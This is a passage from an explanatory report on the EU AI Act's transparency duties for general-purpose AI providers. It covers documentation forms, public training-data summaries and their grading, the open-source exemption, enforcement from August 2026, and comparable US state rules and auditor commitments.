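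Under Article 53, companies building on a model should understand its limitations. Surprisingly, as the last row of the table shows, Annex XII does not list test results among the things they must receive. Test results broken down by group were the main point of Mitchell and colleagues' model card.

### A form that regulators may never request

Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter contains the *Model Documentation Form*, which requires different levels of precision for different readers.

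| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and processor-days for each type of chip | A range, such as one to three months | Nothing |

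Providers fill in other fields with short descriptions. The recommended length is 400 words for the training process, for example, and 400 for any measures to detect unsuitable data, such as child sexual abuse material. If providers have evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash of the weights, they must also supply it.

The form deals with part of the "hidden heritage" problem that Chae and colleagues describe. If a provider fine-tuned another company's model, it must name that model to all three groups. If it trained its model on another model's outputs, it must describe the model that generated them, but only to regulators.

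Companies building on the model should receive their part of the form without asking. Regulators receive theirs only if the AI Office requests it, so a provider could complete the whole form without any official ever reading it. The AI Office may request only the items it strictly needs for a stated purpose, and it must keep them confidential.

### The public summary

The template for the public summary is six pages long. The Commission calls it a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). As Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, the first part identifies the provider, the model and the kinds of data. The second covers data sources: public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. The provider explains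 in the third how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Providers must name the main public datasets and give the identifiers of their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. PYMNTS reports that they must also list the top 10% of scraped domain names by the amount of data collected. If a provider scraped a million domains, for example, it would list 100,000 of them, which might account for most of the text. The owners of the other 900,000 could not tell from the list whether the provider had used their sites.

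The synthetic data section has separate fields for models that generated the data and are on the market, and for those that are not. If providers fill these in properly, users can learn some of the lineage that model cards leave out.

### What open-source models are exempt from

The first two duties, technical documentation and information for other companies, do not apply to free and open-source models. For a model to qualify, its provider must release it under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its design and use.

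Qwen3-8B-Base fails the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition, but it seems to meet the conditions for the exemption.

The provider of an exempt model still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and must cooperate with the authorities. The reason, according to Recital 104 of the Act, is that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the provider complied with copyright law.

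The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. According to the recital, openness alone is not a sufficient reason to excuse their providers. This makes sense because someone who downloads the weights can measure the model's size and test it, but cannot discover which dangers the developer tested for, what it found or how much effort it put into testing. Regulators also have more reason to want this information about an open-weight model, since the provider cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

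### One example: gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began to apply to new models. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows everything the exemption requires, and OpenAI has published the model's weights, design and instructions for use.

The remaining question is whether the model has systemic risk. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train it. An H100 processor can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, so the theoretical maximum is

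2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is below the 10²⁵ threshold, and real training runs usually achieve well under the maximum. The model is therefore probably exempt, although the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

| Audience | What OpenAI must supply if the model is exempt | What it would have to supply if the model had systemic risk |
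|---|---|---|
| AI Office and national authorities, on request | Cooperation, but no standing technical documentation | Number of weights (1.2 × 10¹¹), data, training method, computing power, energy use, test criteria and results, attempts to attack the model |
| Companies building on the model | Nothing beyond what is already public | Design, size, licence, formats and maximum lengths of inputs and outputs, technical requirements, type and origin of the data |
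| The public | Summary of the training content | The same summary |

OpenAI needs a copyright policy in either case. If the model had systemic risk, OpenAI might also have to show the AI Office its thresholds for "High" capability, because Annex XI lists "evaluation criteria" among the things to document. OpenAI did not share those thresholds with METR.

So the summary is the only new document that OpenAI clearly owes the public for this model. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a survey by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists gpt-oss among 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab could not find one by early December 2026. The lab calls this analysis preliminary.

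### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. That extension covers DeepSeek-R1, for example.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It left the duties in Article 53 in place.

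The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models to test them, and order providers to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU's model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A unit of that size could not routinely retest every model on the market.

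The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models.

Some of the first requests concerned outside review of the kind METR does. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they respond to safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published a training summary, how they comply with copyright law. A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

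In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission could make a company switch off a hosted model in the EU, but it could not retrieve open weights that people had already downloaded.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list, so they have to show compliance another way.

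### Grading the published summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI Accountability Lab, tested whether published summaries meet the template. They turned it into 242 questions and scored each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), giving more weight to the important questions. They calculated overall scores for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

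In January 2026 the researchers could find only five documents to grade. One was a data summary for Microsoft's Phi-4 that did not mention the AI Act. Microsoft answered a question about whether the training data included public data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The leading developers had published nothing that the researchers recognised as a summary, although several had already signed the code.

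The lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, within a week of the start of enforcement. By early December it had found 80 and graded 64. The timing suggests that companies responded more to the threat of fines than to the duty itself, which was already a year old when most of these summaries appeared. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100, from AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

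| Model | Transparency overall | Usefulness overall | Transparency about public datasets | Transparency about scraped data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | 75 | 73 | 69 | 65 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 67 | 70 | 54 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 66 | 47 | 46 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 61 | 53 | 6 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 58 | 49 | 41 | 69 |
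| DeepSeek-V4 | 43 | 41 | 54 | 0 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 32 | 24 | 3 | 0 |

Only 11 of the 64 summaries received a B+ or better for usefulness, nearly all from small or non-profit developers. None from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI received higher than a C. Signing the code seems to make little difference, since Meta, which did not sign it, received about the same grades as Anthropic, which did.

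The scores also depend on how much a provider has to disclose. A provider that scraped no websites gets full marks for saying so, while one that scraped millions has much more to explain. Bria, which makes image generators, also did well, partly because it trained only on licensed data. The researchers treated optional fields as mandatory, so a provider could get a low score without breaking the law. They could check a summary against the template but not against the training data, so a false summary could have received an A.

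In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab reports that most providers say they used Common Crawl, the web archive behind LAION-5B, but do not say which version. Common Crawl regularly publishes new versions, so outsiders cannot look up which pages a model was trained on. The lab also found no provider that named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Some providers wrote, for example, that they "may" filter out illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether they did.

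Fine-tuned models create another gap. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, someone who modifies a model and becomes its new provider has to document only the modification. Blankvoort and colleagues could not tell what the law requires when the original model has no summary, as with Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B. If the original was released before August 2025, its provider may not have to publish a summary until 2027.

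### Too thin or too revealing?

Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed a more detailed template. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future complains that the AI Office adopted its categories of data sources but replaced exact dataset sizes with broad ranges. Bruegel's *European Union still caught AI copyright bind* similarly criticizes the rule that providers list only the most relevant scraped domains.

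Under Recital 107 of the Act, the public summary of training content should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, so that people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, can enforce their rights. It serves that purpose poorly. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the provider used a particular work. A novelist who suspects a company of training on a pirated copy of their book still has to prove it in court, probably without access to the dataset.

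If providers filled in the template properly, researchers would know the names and versions of the public datasets and could search those datasets for benchmark questions, which would reveal some contamination. They still could not examine the private data or repeat the kind of analysis that Goodfire did on Olmo.

Providers worry about revealing too much. A list of sources could help competitors, which is one reason the Act keeps the more detailed documentation confidential. The Law Society of Ireland adds that the summaries could expose providers to lawsuits in some jurisdictions. That risk is real, but the summaries are meant to enable such lawsuits where a provider has used someone's work unlawfully. The objection is stronger where courts have not yet settled whether training on such work is lawful, since the most candid provider may be the first to be sued.

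The work of preparing a public summary of training data is a weak reason for not publishing one. SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration, completed a summary for its Bielik model, and *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article for Tech Policy Press, argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to do the same. A large company may need longer to trace and describe its sources, but it has far more staff and needs records of those sources anyway to respect copyright opt-outs.

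*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should decide who a report is for and what decision it will inform. By that standard, a website owner needs a tool for checking a single domain more than a list of the largest domains. A provider could offer such a tool without publishing the rest of its list.

### American laws and outside auditors

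California's AB 2013 is the closest American equivalent to the EU summary. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes it as requiring developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets, and compares such rules to nutrition labels. An inspector can check a nutrition label by testing the food, but nobody can recover the full list of a model's training data from its weights.

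Other state laws govern how companies manage serious risks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and that New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

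The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

| Rule | Document | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation, information for other companies, public data summary | The AI Office may request documents and test models, but no routine audit |
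| California AB 2013 | Public summary of training datasets | No independent audit |
| California SB 53 | Public safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | No independent audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Public safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No independent audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California and New York | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| White House commitments | Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 | Outside auditors, but voluntary |

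Under the White House timetable, the companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Until then, the auditors can check little more than whether each company follows its own rules.
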